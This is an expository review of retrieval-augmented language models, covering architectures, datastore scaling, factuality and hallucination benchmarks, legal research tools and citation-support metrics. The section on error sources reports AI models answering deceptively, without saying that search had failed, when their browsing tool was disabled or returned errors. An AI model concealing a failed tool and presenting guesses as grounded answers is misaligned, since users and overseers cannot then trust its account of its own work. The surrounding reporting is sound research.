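When tested without retrieval, the model trained with retrieval recalled far fewer facts and was slightly better at syntax. Samuel and colleagues infer that it used the capacity freed from storing facts for grammar. It was also worse at using information from earlier in a long passage. They think it had learned to rely on the retrieved paraphrase for this, since its LAMBADA score improved when they restored retrieval.

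These are small models, and a real retriever almost never finds a passage that restates the whole input. When the researchers replaced half of the paraphrases with random text, the T-REx score was 49.1, much closer to that of the model trained without retrieval. How much knowledge moves out of the weights seems to depend on how reliable retrieval is during training. This may be why RETRO, whose neighbours are often unhelpful, does nearly as well as an ordinary model when retrieval is off. *Co-LMLM* (2026) likewise observes that most retrieval methods leave the knowledge in the weights largely intact, but its own method moves factual phrases into an external index during pre-training.

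Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, found a similar trade-off in models with up to 3.3 billion parameters. They inserted search queries and real search results into the training documents, and trained the models to predict everything except the results. These models did worse than ordinary ones in closed-book tests but more often gave the answer supported by the supplied text, even when the researchers had made that text false. Fine-tuning the ordinary models on many search examples did not fully close the gap in question answering. But the advantage may not last as models grow. When all the models used the same search queries, the search-trained ones did better at 400 million and 1.4 billion parameters but worse at 3.3 billion.

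Ponkshe and colleagues also trained a 360-million-parameter model on search results that always contained the missing fact. When the model was given such results, its perplexity on new documents was 5.03, compared with 7.44 for the model trained and tested on ordinary results. But with ordinary search, it answered 9.7% of single-fact questions correctly, compared with 12.2% for the other model.

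## Why do most current systems put retrieved text in the prompt?

Most current systems put retrieved text in the prompt because this works with any language model, including commercial models whose weights are secret. A developer can use the strongest general model available and switch to a better one later without rebuilding the datastore. Pre-training with retrieval still seems to help, but in NVIDIA's 2023 comparison it helped much less than putting the best passage in the prompt.

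### Passages as ordinary input

The simplest version runs one search per question and pastes the results above the question. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* by placing retrieved documents before the input of an unchanged model. This improved its predictions about as much as making the model two to three times larger.

Shi, Min and colleagues (2023) left the language model unchanged in *REPLUG* because many of the best models were available only through an API, an interface that accepts text and returns predictions. Outsiders could not add RETRO's attention layers to such a model or train it jointly with a retriever, as Atlas requires. Even models with public weights could be too expensive to fine-tune. The 176-billion-parameter BLOOM required 72 graphics processors at about $15,000 each.

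Models at the time accepted only short inputs, which limited the number of passages. REPLUG therefore runs the model once for each passage $d$ and mixes the resulting probabilities for the next token $y$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{d} \lambda(d,x)\; p(y \mid d \circ x)$$

Here $d \circ x$ is the passage followed by the input, and the weights $\lambda$ are a softmax of the retriever's similarity scores. RAG-Token uses essentially the same sum, but with a generator trained for it. Ten passages require ten runs of the model. Current models accept much longer inputs, so a system can usually put all the passages in one prompt. This also lets the model compare them.

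The retriever can still learn from a frozen language model. In a second version of REPLUG, a GPT-3 model scores 20 passages by how probable each makes the true continuation of a text, and training moves the retriever's probabilities towards those scores. This resembles Atlas's perplexity distillation, except that the language model stays frozen.

The largest GPT-3 model improved from 0.80 to 0.77 bits per byte on the Pile with the original retriever, and to 0.75 with the trained one. Some of this gain may come from leakage, because the datastore came from the Pile's training text and Shi and colleagues did no filtering beyond the dataset's own deduplication.

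The results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, show why developers preferred this approach. Codex, a general OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, scored 68.3 without retrieval, 71.4 with REPLUG and 71.8 with the trained retriever. Atlas scored 47.9. This comparison is a poor test of the two methods because Codex was 16 times larger. But developers had to choose between existing systems, and Codex was 20 points ahead even without retrieval.

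### Searches that the model chooses to run

A fixed search step uses the question as its query, which works badly when the answer depends on several facts. In model-directed search, the language model writes the queries and can base each one on earlier results. WebGPT, an early example that OpenAI introduced in 2021, could send queries to a search engine, open pages and collect quotations before writing an answer. Wang and colleagues note that its training used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer.

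Developers have since made search a standard tool for general models. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning to teach its o3 model when and how to use tools, including web search. According to Anthropic's documentation for its web search tool, Claude decides whether to search, the API runs the search and returns the results, and the process can repeat within one request. The results still reach the model as ordinary input.

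A model that controls its own searches can also fail to search when it should. *Co-LMLM* measured this in a model with 360 million parameters that produces a special token whenever it needs a fact. Forcing a lookup before every answer raised the model's score from 36.9 to 43.3 on TriviaQA and from 21.7 to 27.6 on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions. On PopQA, which covers obscure people and things, forcing a lookup corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct answers wrong. The researchers also examined 45 wrong PopQA answers and found that the model had retrieved the wrong text in 32 cases, had not looked up the right thing in 12, and had misused a correct result in only one. Larger models may be better at deciding when to search, but they still depend on what the search returns.

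### NVIDIA's comparison

Wang and colleagues asked whether developers should pre-train with retrieval at all. They trained GPT and RETRO models of similar size on the same 330 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them to answer questions using passages from DPR. The table gives exact match for the largest version of each:

| Model | Where the passages go | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
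| GPT | No passages | 36.1 | 45.1 |
| RETRO | All in the encoder | 40.9 | 59.9 |
| GPT with retrieval | Top passage in the prompt | 50.9 | 60.9 |
| RETRO++ | Top passage in the prompt, the rest in the encoder | 54.1 | 66.7 |

The argument for putting retrieved text in the prompt is based on how poorly the plain RETRO used its encoder. GPT with one passage in its prompt beat RETRO on both datasets, even though GPT was pre-trained without retrieval.

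RETRO++ did beat GPT with retrieval on both datasets at every model size tested, but GPT received only the top passage, while RETRO++ received several. When asked who invented the first home video security system, GPT answered "sanders associates". The top passage is about Sanders Associates, a defence contractor where engineers developed the first home video game console. RETRO++ correctly named Marie Van Brittan Brown, who appears in the third passage. GPT never received that passage, so the 3.2-point lead on Natural Questions combines the effects of pre-training and more evidence. A GPT model with all the passages in its prompt would have been a fairer comparison.

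The lead was smaller without fine-tuning on the questions. RETRO++ scored 25.93 and GPT with retrieval scored 24.43. After both were trained to follow instructions, they scored 31.16 and 29.75, a difference of about 51 of the 3,610 test questions. This training raised each model's score by over 5 points, more than three times the difference between them.

Pre-training with retrieval takes 12–26% more GPU time, which may be worthwhile for a company that is about to train a model anyway, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to use an existing one.

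Putting retrieved text in the prompt can also make a model much less accurate. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text, the largest GPT model scored 72.3 without retrieval. When Wang and colleagues put RETRO's top neighbour in front of the input, the score fell to 24.1, about chance level. They suspect that the model gave too much weight to noisy text. Codex improved with REPLUG without extra training, so the problem is not general, but the HellaSwag result does show that a model needs either relevant passages or training in ignoring irrelevant ones.

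### How much pre-training can a datastore replace?

Singh and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of text between training and retrieval. They trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, without retrieval. At test time, a frozen retriever found five passages for each question and the system put them in the prompt. The passages came from datastores of different sizes, built from web text held out of training. Each smaller datastore was a subset of the larger ones, so that only the size varied.

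They then fitted a formula for the perplexity $L$ of the correct answer. With the units absorbed into the constants, it is

$$L = A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta} + L_0 - C\, N^{-\delta} \left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{-\zeta} \log(1 + \eta R)$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $R$ the number of tokens in the datastore. The researchers fitted the other constants separately for each benchmark. The first three terms describe a model without retrieval, which improves with size and training towards a floor of $L_0$. The last term is the gain from retrieval. If $\delta$ is positive, larger models gain less, and if $\zeta$ is positive, models with more training per parameter gain less.

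On Natural Questions, $\delta$ is 0.60. A model ten times larger, with the same number of training tokens per parameter, therefore gets $10^{-0.60}$, or about a quarter, of the improvement in perplexity. On CommonsenseQA both exponents are negative, so larger models gain more. The formula predicted held-out results with an average error of 6.3%. It also predicted the 3-billion-parameter model's results well from the smaller models, but it poorly predicted the 30-million-parameter model's results from the larger ones.

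Singh and colleagues calculated how much extra training would have given the same improvement as retrieval. Above roughly five training tokens per parameter, one token in the datastore replaced more than one token of training. Models in practical use are far past that point. SmolLM2-360M, an open model that *Co-LMLM* uses for comparison, was trained on 4 trillion tokens, or about 11,000 per parameter. But the experiments stopped at 150 tokens per parameter, and replacing a lot of training doesn't imply a large gain, because once further training hardly helps, it takes a great deal of it to match even a tiny improvement from retrieval.

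Counting tokens also leaves out how much computation retrieval takes. The retriever has 8 billion parameters, more than any of the language models tested. By the paper's formulas, embedding a token for the datastore takes about 2.7 times as much computation as training the 1-billion-parameter model on it, and slightly less than training the 3-billion-parameter model. The datastore only has to be embedded once, and many models can share it, but the passages in the prompt add computation to every question. For the two largest models, a million questions would add about 2% of the computation used in pre-training, so the added computation would match pre-training after roughly 50 million questions.

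A developer with a fixed budget can also use the same text for both training and retrieval. Singh and colleagues found that most of the gain from retrieval remains when the datastore contains text the model has already trained on.

### Memories made of vectors

Some recent models look up learned vectors instead of text. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a memory module from DeepSeek and Peking University. At each position in a text, Engram takes two short sequences, the last two tokens and the last three. Fixed formulas called hash functions convert each sequence into row numbers in large tables, and Engram joins the vectors in those rows into one vector $e_t$. Training sets the values in the tables, as it does the model's other weights.

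The same phrase always leads to the same rows, whatever the rest of the text is about. A gate therefore compares the memory with $h_t$, the model's own vector for the context so far:

$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{h_t^{\top} W_K e_t}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

This leaves out a step that normalises the vectors. $W_K$ is a learned matrix, $d$ is the length of the vectors, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The module multiplies the retrieved content by $\alpha_t$ before adding it to the model's calculation, so memory that doesn't fit the context has little effect. In English text, $\alpha_t$ is largest at the end of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

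Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small subnetworks and uses only a few for each token. They replaced 17 of the model's 72 selectable subnetworks with Engram's memory, keeping the total at 26.7 billion parameters. The MMLU score rose from 57.4 to 60.4 and TriviaQA from 48.8 to 50.7, while PopQA hardly changed. BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, showed a larger gain, from 50.9 to 55.9. The researchers think this is because the early layers no longer have to identify what common phrases refer to, which leaves more of the network for reasoning.

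With the memory switched off, the model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 81–93% of its reading comprehension scores. The model had never trained without the memory, so some of the loss may come from the disruption rather than from missing facts. But reading comprehension fell much less under the same disruption, which suggests that much of the model's factual knowledge was in the memory tables.

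People cannot read the knowledge stored in Engram as they can read REALM's. REALM uses its vectors only to find a passage, then gives the passage's text to the reader model. In Engram, the vector itself is the content. Its numbers have meaning only in combination with the matrices and layers trained alongside it, and no source document is attached. Unrelated phrases can also share a row, because there are far more possible phrases than rows. An engineer can find out which rows a phrase used and how far the gate opened, but not what statement the rows contributed. An engineer can correct a date in REALM's datastore by editing a sentence, but Engram has no sentence to edit, and changing a row could affect other phrases that use it.

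*MLP Memory* (2025) has the same limitation. It trains a network to imitate a retriever over the whole pre-training dataset, then mixes the network's predictions with the language model's, much as kNN-LM does with its retrieved tokens. Unlike kNN-LM, whose predictions come from identifiable places in a text, the network has no separate entries to inspect.

### Training a model to look up text

Other researchers train models with an external memory that people can read. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) moves facts about people, places and other entities into a database during pre-training. *Co-LMLM* extends this to almost any factual phrase. An automatic annotator marks the phrases in the training text, and the model learns to produce a lookup token at those points instead of learning to predict the words in the phrases. The model's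 internal vector at that token is the search query, and the system inserts the best-matching phrase, which has a known source document, into the text.

The researchers compared this with ordinary retrieval in the prompt, using four Wikipedia passages that BM25 had found. All four rows are for models with 360 million parameters and the same 90 billion tokens of web text for pre-training:

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx |
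|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary model, passages in the prompt | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| *Co-LMLM* | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| *Co-LMLM*, passages in the prompt | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

The trained memory did better on PopQA and SimpleQA, while putting retrieved passages in the prompt did better on TriviaQA and T-REx. A stronger retriever than BM25 might have changed these results. Adding passages to the prompt also improved *Co-LMLM* on every test, so the two methods work together.

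SmolLM2-360M, which had ordinary training on 4 trillion tokens, scored 52.2 on TriviaQA with the same kind of prompt. That was ahead of *Co-LMLM* with passages, but it was well behind on PopQA, at 36.9. So the trained memory has an advantage on obscure facts, at least in small models. But a developer has to annotate the pre-training text and train a new model to get that advantage, and the researchers have not yet tested the method on models larger than 360 million parameters.

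## Do retrieval-augmented models make fewer factual errors?

Retrieval usually reduces factual errors, but the reduction varies widely. It is large for obscure facts stated outright on a single web page, but was small in NVIDIA's controlled test of RETRO. Retrieval can also cause errors, because a model often answers even when the retrieved passage doesn't contain the answer.

### The samples behind RETRO's claim

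Borgeaud and colleagues ran no factuality benchmark, so their claim that retrieval makes language models "more factual" rests on their samples of generated text.

One sample continues a hand-picked prompt: "Beavers are interesting animals that live near rivers. They build". RETRO soon moves from beavers to frogs, golden retrievers, kangaroos, meerkats and penguins when retrieval is off. With retrieval on, it stays on the topic of beavers and describes how they cut down trees and steer with their tails.

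The samples differ mainly in focus rather than truth. Most of the sentences about other animals are roughly true, and the sample with retrieval mistakenly uses "beaver dams" for the beavers' houses, although both passages retrieved for that part of the text use "lodges". The *Hamlet* sample shows that RETRO can reproduce a text from its datastore, which is different from making true statements about the world.

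### NVIDIA's controlled test

Wang and colleagues later tested the claim directly by comparing their 1.5-billion-parameter RETRO model with the matching 1.3-billion-parameter GPT model. They used FactualityPrompts, a benchmark in which each model continues a short text, either true or false, and automatic scorers compare the continuation with Wikipedia. RETRO retrieved from Wikipedia every 64 tokens.

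The benchmark has two metrics. The named-entity error rate measures how often a continuation names something, such as a person or place, that doesn't appear in the reference text. The entailment ratio is the share of continuations that a trained classifier labels as following from the reference text. A factual model should have a low error rate and a high entailment ratio.

| Prompts and decoding | Entity errors, GPT (%) | Entity errors, RETRO (%) | Entailed, GPT (%) | Entailed, RETRO (%) |
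|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, greedy | 39.87 | 37.42 | 12.91 | 16.66 |
| Nonfactual, greedy | 45.02 | 42.45 | 8.75 | 10.88 |
| Factual, sampling | 52.42 | 52.14 | 2.93 | 3.11 |
| Nonfactual, sampling | 56.82 | 56.75 | 2.04 | 2.06 |

RETRO had a small but consistent advantage in greedy decoding, where the model always outputs the most probable token. The advantage almost disappeared when the model used sampling, drawing each token at random from the most probable ones, which together make up 90% of the probability. A retrieved passage can make the right name the most probable one and still leave the wrong names likely enough to be drawn.

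The decoding method affected entity errors far more than retrieval did. On factual prompts, switching GPT from sampling to greedy decoding cut these errors by 12.6 points, while switching from GPT to RETRO under greedy decoding cut them by 2.5 points.

Neither metric counts false statements directly. A name missing from the reference text may still be correct, and a true sentence may go beyond what the text implies. The scores are therefore better for comparing the two models than for estimating how often either is wrong.

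The small gain probably has several causes. RETRO's frozen retriever finds text that resembles the previous chunk, and that text may be on the right subject but lack the fact the model needs next. The passages also stay the same for 64 tokens, even if the text changes subject sooner. Both models had already trained on Wikipedia, so retrieval gave RETRO no new information. RETRO's weak score on Natural Questions also suggests that it makes poor use of its encoder's output.

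The gain was smaller still on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. On MC1, the share of questions for which the model gives the single correct option a higher probability than any wrong one, RETRO scored 0.248 and GPT 0.234. That difference is about 11 of the 817 questions and could easily be chance. On MC2, the share of probability that a model gives to all the true options together, RETRO scored 0.439 and GPT 0.435.

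Wang and colleagues point out that retrieval can't help with some of these questions, such as "Are all dogs dogs?" or "Are you conscious?" They also tried RETRO with three datastores, and the MC1 scores ranged only from 0.242 to 0.248. That range is too narrow to support their suggestion that a larger datastore or a trained retriever improves accuracy.

### Why question-answering scores are indirect evidence

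Retrieval has a much larger effect on question answering, where RETRO scored about 15 points higher than a similar closed-book model on Natural Questions. But exact match scores both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero, so it can't show whether a system makes fewer false statements or just answers more questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report, shows that models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. On SimpleQA, without web access, the small model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly. Its successor, GPT-5 Thinking Mini, answered 22% correctly but only 26% wrongly, because it declined to answer about half. The newer model is therefore much safer for someone who would act on its answers, despite its slightly lower accuracy.

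Reference answers can also be wrong. One Natural Questions item in Wang and colleagues' study is about the location of the hotel used in the film *The Shining*. RETRO++ answered "stanley hotel" and got full credit. GPT answered "estes park colorado", the town where the Stanley Hotel stands, and got none. But according to the passages RETRO++ retrieved, the film used Timberline Lodge in Oregon for its exterior shots, and the Stanley appeared in a later television version.

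### Conversation and obscure subjects

Stronger evidence that retrieval reduces false statements came from dialogue. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) built chatbots that retrieved Wikipedia passages before each reply. Human judges found made-up facts in 68% of the replies from BART, a model without retrieval, but in fewer than 10% of those from the best versions with retrieval. Giving the chatbot 25 passages instead of 5 made it more engaging but increased the errors.

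This effect is far larger than in NVIDIA's test, and the tasks explain much of the difference. The conversations were about specific Wikipedia topics, so a good passage usually existed, and the researchers had trained the models to base their replies on it. The small BART model also stored few facts in its parameters, which left more room for improvement.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) studied how the benefit of retrieval depends on a subject's popularity, which they measured by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. They created PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, and found that larger models did better mainly on popular subjects and hardly improved on obscure ones. On obscure subjects, models with retrieval beat far larger models without it.

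But retrieval also replaced correct answers with wrong ones. For the largest GPT-3 model, the questions divided as follows:

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without retrieval** | 24% | 10% |
| **Wrong without retrieval** | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval raised accuracy from 34% to 41%. It corrected the answers to 17% of questions but introduced errors on another 10%. Most of the new errors came from bad passages. The top retrieved passage contained the answer for 42% of all questions, but for only 14% of those where retrieval introduced an error. Mallen and colleagues therefore had the system retrieve only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold, which worked better than always retrieving.

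### When the passage lacks the answer

A passage can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls retrieved text sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer, and uses a language model to judge this for each question. This makes it possible to tell whether an error came from the retrieved text or from the model's use of it.

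Large models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro usually answered correctly when the retrieved text contained enough information to answer the question, but when it didn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Smaller models made mistakes even when the text was sufficient.

Retrieved text that lacks the information needed to answer a question can lead to more errors than no text. Gemma, a small Google model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without retrieved text and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient text. Without text, it mostly declined to answer. Related text seems to make a model more likely to answer, even if the text doesn't contain the answer.

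A system that refused whenever the retrieved text was insufficient would lose some correct answers, because the models often got such questions right. They could draw on their parametric knowledge or make a lucky guess. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency judgment with the model's confidence to decide when to answer. Among the answers given, this raised the share that were correct by 2–10%.

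### Legal research tools

Commercial products have shown the same limits. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three legal research tools in *Hallucination-Free?*, a title that refers to the vendors' advertising. The tools retrieve from large, professionally edited collections of cases and statutes. The researchers asked each tool about 200 questions and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it.

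Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43%. The comparison is not controlled, because the products differ from GPT-4 in more than retrieval, but it suggests that a good datastore reduces errors but is far from eliminating them.

The individual errors show why a good collection isn't enough. Asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI drew on a real but outdated source and described the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. Westlaw's tool made up a statement and attributed it to the federal bankruptcy rules. Practical Law's tool accepted the question's false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision legalising same-sex marriage, and added more false details.

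### Current models with and without search

Models with web search now answer most short factual questions correctly. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 Thinking got 55% of SimpleQA right without the web, and *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.1% with web search. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, so there is little room left to improve.

OpenAI also measured errors in longer answers, using public benchmarks that ask for biographies (FActScore) or for detailed accounts of objects and concepts (LongFact). Its o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them on the web. The error rates, in percent of claims, come from two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*:

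| Model | Search | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Off | 5.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |
| o3 | On | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Off | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | On | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Search reduced the error rate in every case, most of all in biographies, which depend on many specific facts. This fits Mallen and colleagues' finding about obscure subjects. But the choice of model mattered more. GPT-5 Thinking without search made fewer errors than o3 with search on all three tests.

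*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different task, detecting and correcting hallucinations in text. Web search helped weaker models more than stronger ones, but a weaker model with search could still do worse than a top model without it. Even with a better search engine, a model has to recognise which results are relevant and what follows from them.

Real use produces more errors than these benchmarks suggest. The benchmarks mostly cover well-documented subjects, where errors are rarer. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that, on prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations and with browsing on, 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims contained an error and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. These rates are rough, since human reviewers agreed with the automatic grader on only 75% of claims.

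An error rate per claim can make a model seem more reliable than it is, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* acknowledges. If 4.5% of claims were wrong and errors were independent, a response with seven claims would contain at least one error about 28% of the time. Only 4.8% of responses had a major error, so most responses with errors would have only minor ones.

### A harder test

Fan and colleagues designed *HalluHard* to be difficult even for models that can use search. It contains 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model asks two follow-up questions after each one. The tested model must cite a source for each factual claim, except in programming conversations. An automatic judge finds the source, reads its full text and decides whether it supports the claim.

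The table shows the share of claims that failed this check. For programming, it shows the share of responses that used a software package, function or similar item that doesn't exist.

| Domain | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
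| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

On average, search cut the rate by half for Claude and by almost a third for GPT. But it didn't help Claude with programming or GPT with legal questions, most of which came from Magesh and colleagues' study. Differences of two or three points mean little, because the judge disagreed with human annotators on 12% of its decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

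A true claim can fail this test if its citation is wrong, and a model without search has to cite from memory. The fall from 84.0% to 29.6% on research questions therefore reflects better citations as well as more accurate claims. The programming results measure factuality more directly, since a function either exists or doesn't. Search helped only one of the two models there.

Errors can also carry over from one answer to the next. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Once a false reference is in the conversation, it becomes part of the model's context, much like a retrieved passage.

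These models are about a year old, and newer ones make fewer errors. OpenAI tests its recent models on conversations in which users had reported a factual error. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports slightly fewer errors for GPT-5.6 Sol than for its predecessor, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer again for GPT-6 Astra. Neither test compares results with and without search, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from retrieval.

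### Where the errors come from

The errors in these studies have four main sources, and each calls for a different remedy.

When the retriever finds nothing useful or the search fails, the model should say so, but it may instead answer from memory or make something up. OpenAI tested this by disabling the browsing tool or making it return error codes. Its graders classified 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% for GPT-5 Thinking. In a later test of the same kind, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention that search was unavailable.

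Models are especially likely to guess about things that are real but obscure. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about little-known artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented. The researchers suspect that real items leave some trace in the training data, enough to encourage a guess but not enough to make it accurate. Retrieval also helps most with obscure facts, so a failed search does the most harm there.

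**Wrong passage.** The retriever may return a passage that matches the question but is outdated, about something else, or false, including text that an attacker has planted. In NVIDIA's question-answering test, GPT's wrong answer about the home video security system came from such a passage. The passage on the overturned abortion standard had once been correct but was outdated.

Search results can also seem to support a claim when they don't. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) examined how often AI systems recommend nonexistent "skills" (add-ons for AI agents). Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a hallucination rate of 49.4% even with web search and an instruction to verify each name. The made-up names are plausible phrases, so a search can find the same words online even if no skill has that name.

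**Misread passages** are errors in which the right text is available but the model's statement doesn't match it. RETRO's "beaver dams" is a simple example. Fan and colleagues give a subtler one, in which a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced it. That paper requires SimpleQA questions to have answers that don't change over time. A reader who checked only that the citation was real would miss the error.

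**False source.** The model cites something that doesn't exist or gets its details wrong. On *HalluHard*'s research questions, Fan and colleagues measured this separately from claims that the cited source fails to support. A claim can fail on both counts:

| Model | False source (%) | Content not supported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4 | 51.6 |
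| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 |

Search removed most of the false sources, because a model can copy a title and address from the search results. It reduced unsupported content less, because avoiding that requires the model to read the source. Many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the tested models couldn't open from the links they found. The models may therefore have had access to a paper's title and summary but not the details they attributed to it. GPT cited more research papers than Claude, which cited more encyclopedic pages, and this probably explains why GPT's rate of unsupported content remained much higher.

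## Do the cited passages support the answers?

Cited passages often do not support the answers that cite them. In a 2023 audit of four AI search engines, about a quarter of the citations did not support their statements, and the citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. In 2025, journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the news answers they got from four popular assistants.

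### From retrieved passages to citations

REALM, RETRO and Atlas can show which passages they retrieved, but they don't write citations. REALM comes closest because it copies its answer from a passage, which is the obvious source. RETRO retrieves neighbours for every 64 tokens but doesn't link a particular sentence to any one of them. Atlas's decoder combines many passages into one answer. To check such an answer, a reader has to link each statement to a passage and then test whether the passage supports it.

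*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines the usual test. A statement $s$ is "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) if the system supplies a source $P$ and an ordinary reader would agree that "According to $P$, $s$".

The main example is a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*. The user asks how old Harrison was when it came out, and the system answers, "he was 25 years old". This sentence can't be checked on its own because it doesn't identify the person or the date, so the first step is to fill in the context: George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source, a Wikipedia paragraph, gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968. Harrison had turned 25 that February, so the paragraph supports the statement, even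 though it never mentions his age.

Suppose the system adds that this was the first solo album by any member of the Beatles. According to the paragraph, Harrison was in the Beatles and this was his own debut, but the paragraph doesn't give the dates of the other members' solo debuts. It therefore supports the age but not the added claim. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators rate the output as a whole, so one unsupported part makes all of it "not fully attributable".

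The addition may still be true, because the test covers only the relation between statement and source.

People apply the test fairly consistently. Across four datasets, pairs of trained annotators gave the same verdict 88–92% of the time. The annotators agreed less often with two experts, 86% of the time on news summaries and 78% on conversations, and tended to be more lenient. In one case, the answer was about "john mayer" but the relevant part of the document used only "mayer". The annotators accepted it as the same person, but the experts did not.

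### Citation recall and precision

An answer with several statements and citations needs two scores, which Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations together fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts as supporting it if the statement's citations together support all of it and no single one does.

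Here is an invented answer with three statements and four cited pages, A to D. The first statement is adapted from an example by Liu and colleagues.

| Statement | What the cited pages cover | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol. | A: heart health only; B: cholesterol only | Yes | A and B |
| It is easy on the knees and hips. | C: both; D: knees only | Yes | C |
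| It also improves sleep. | No citation | No | – |

Two of the three statements have full support, so recall is 67%. Three of the four citations count, so precision is 75%. Page D doesn't count because page C already supports the whole statement.

Citation recall or precision alone can be misleading. A system that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. A system that wrote ten sentences and gave one good citation would have perfect precision, but nine of its sentences would be unsupported.

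### Retrieving first or citing afterwards

A system can retrieve passages and answer from them, or it can answer from its weights and then look for a passage that supports the answer. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) compared these methods in *Attributed Question Answering*. Each system received questions from Natural Questions and returned a short answer with one Wikipedia paragraph as its source. For 1,000 questions, five raters applied the AIS test to each answer, and their majority judgment determined the result.

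The system that retrieved passages before answering resembled Atlas and used a Fusion-in-Decoder reader with 3 billion parameters. The system that added citations after answering used PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, to answer from memory. It then searched with the question and answer together and cited a passage that contained the answer. In a third method, PaLM produced both the answer and the address of a Wikipedia page from memory, and a keyword search picked a paragraph from that page.

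| Method | Exact match | Attributable, human raters (%) | Attributable, automatic judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve, then answer | 41.1 | 65.5 | 66.3 |
| Same, automatic judge picks the passage | 53.3 | 71.4 | – |
| Answer, then find a source | 49.5 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Same, automatic judge picks the passage | 49.5 | 59.0 | – |
| Answer and page address from memory | 50.1 | 46.0 | 41.5 |

Retrieving passages before answering gave better-supported answers than answering closed-book and then searching for a source, and it did so with a far smaller model. The lead of 10 points is much larger than the standard error of about 1.5. Better selection among the retrieved passages raised the answer-first method's score by only 3 points. A closed-book answer may have no supporting passage, and the search may miss one that exists. A source found after the answer also can't have produced it.

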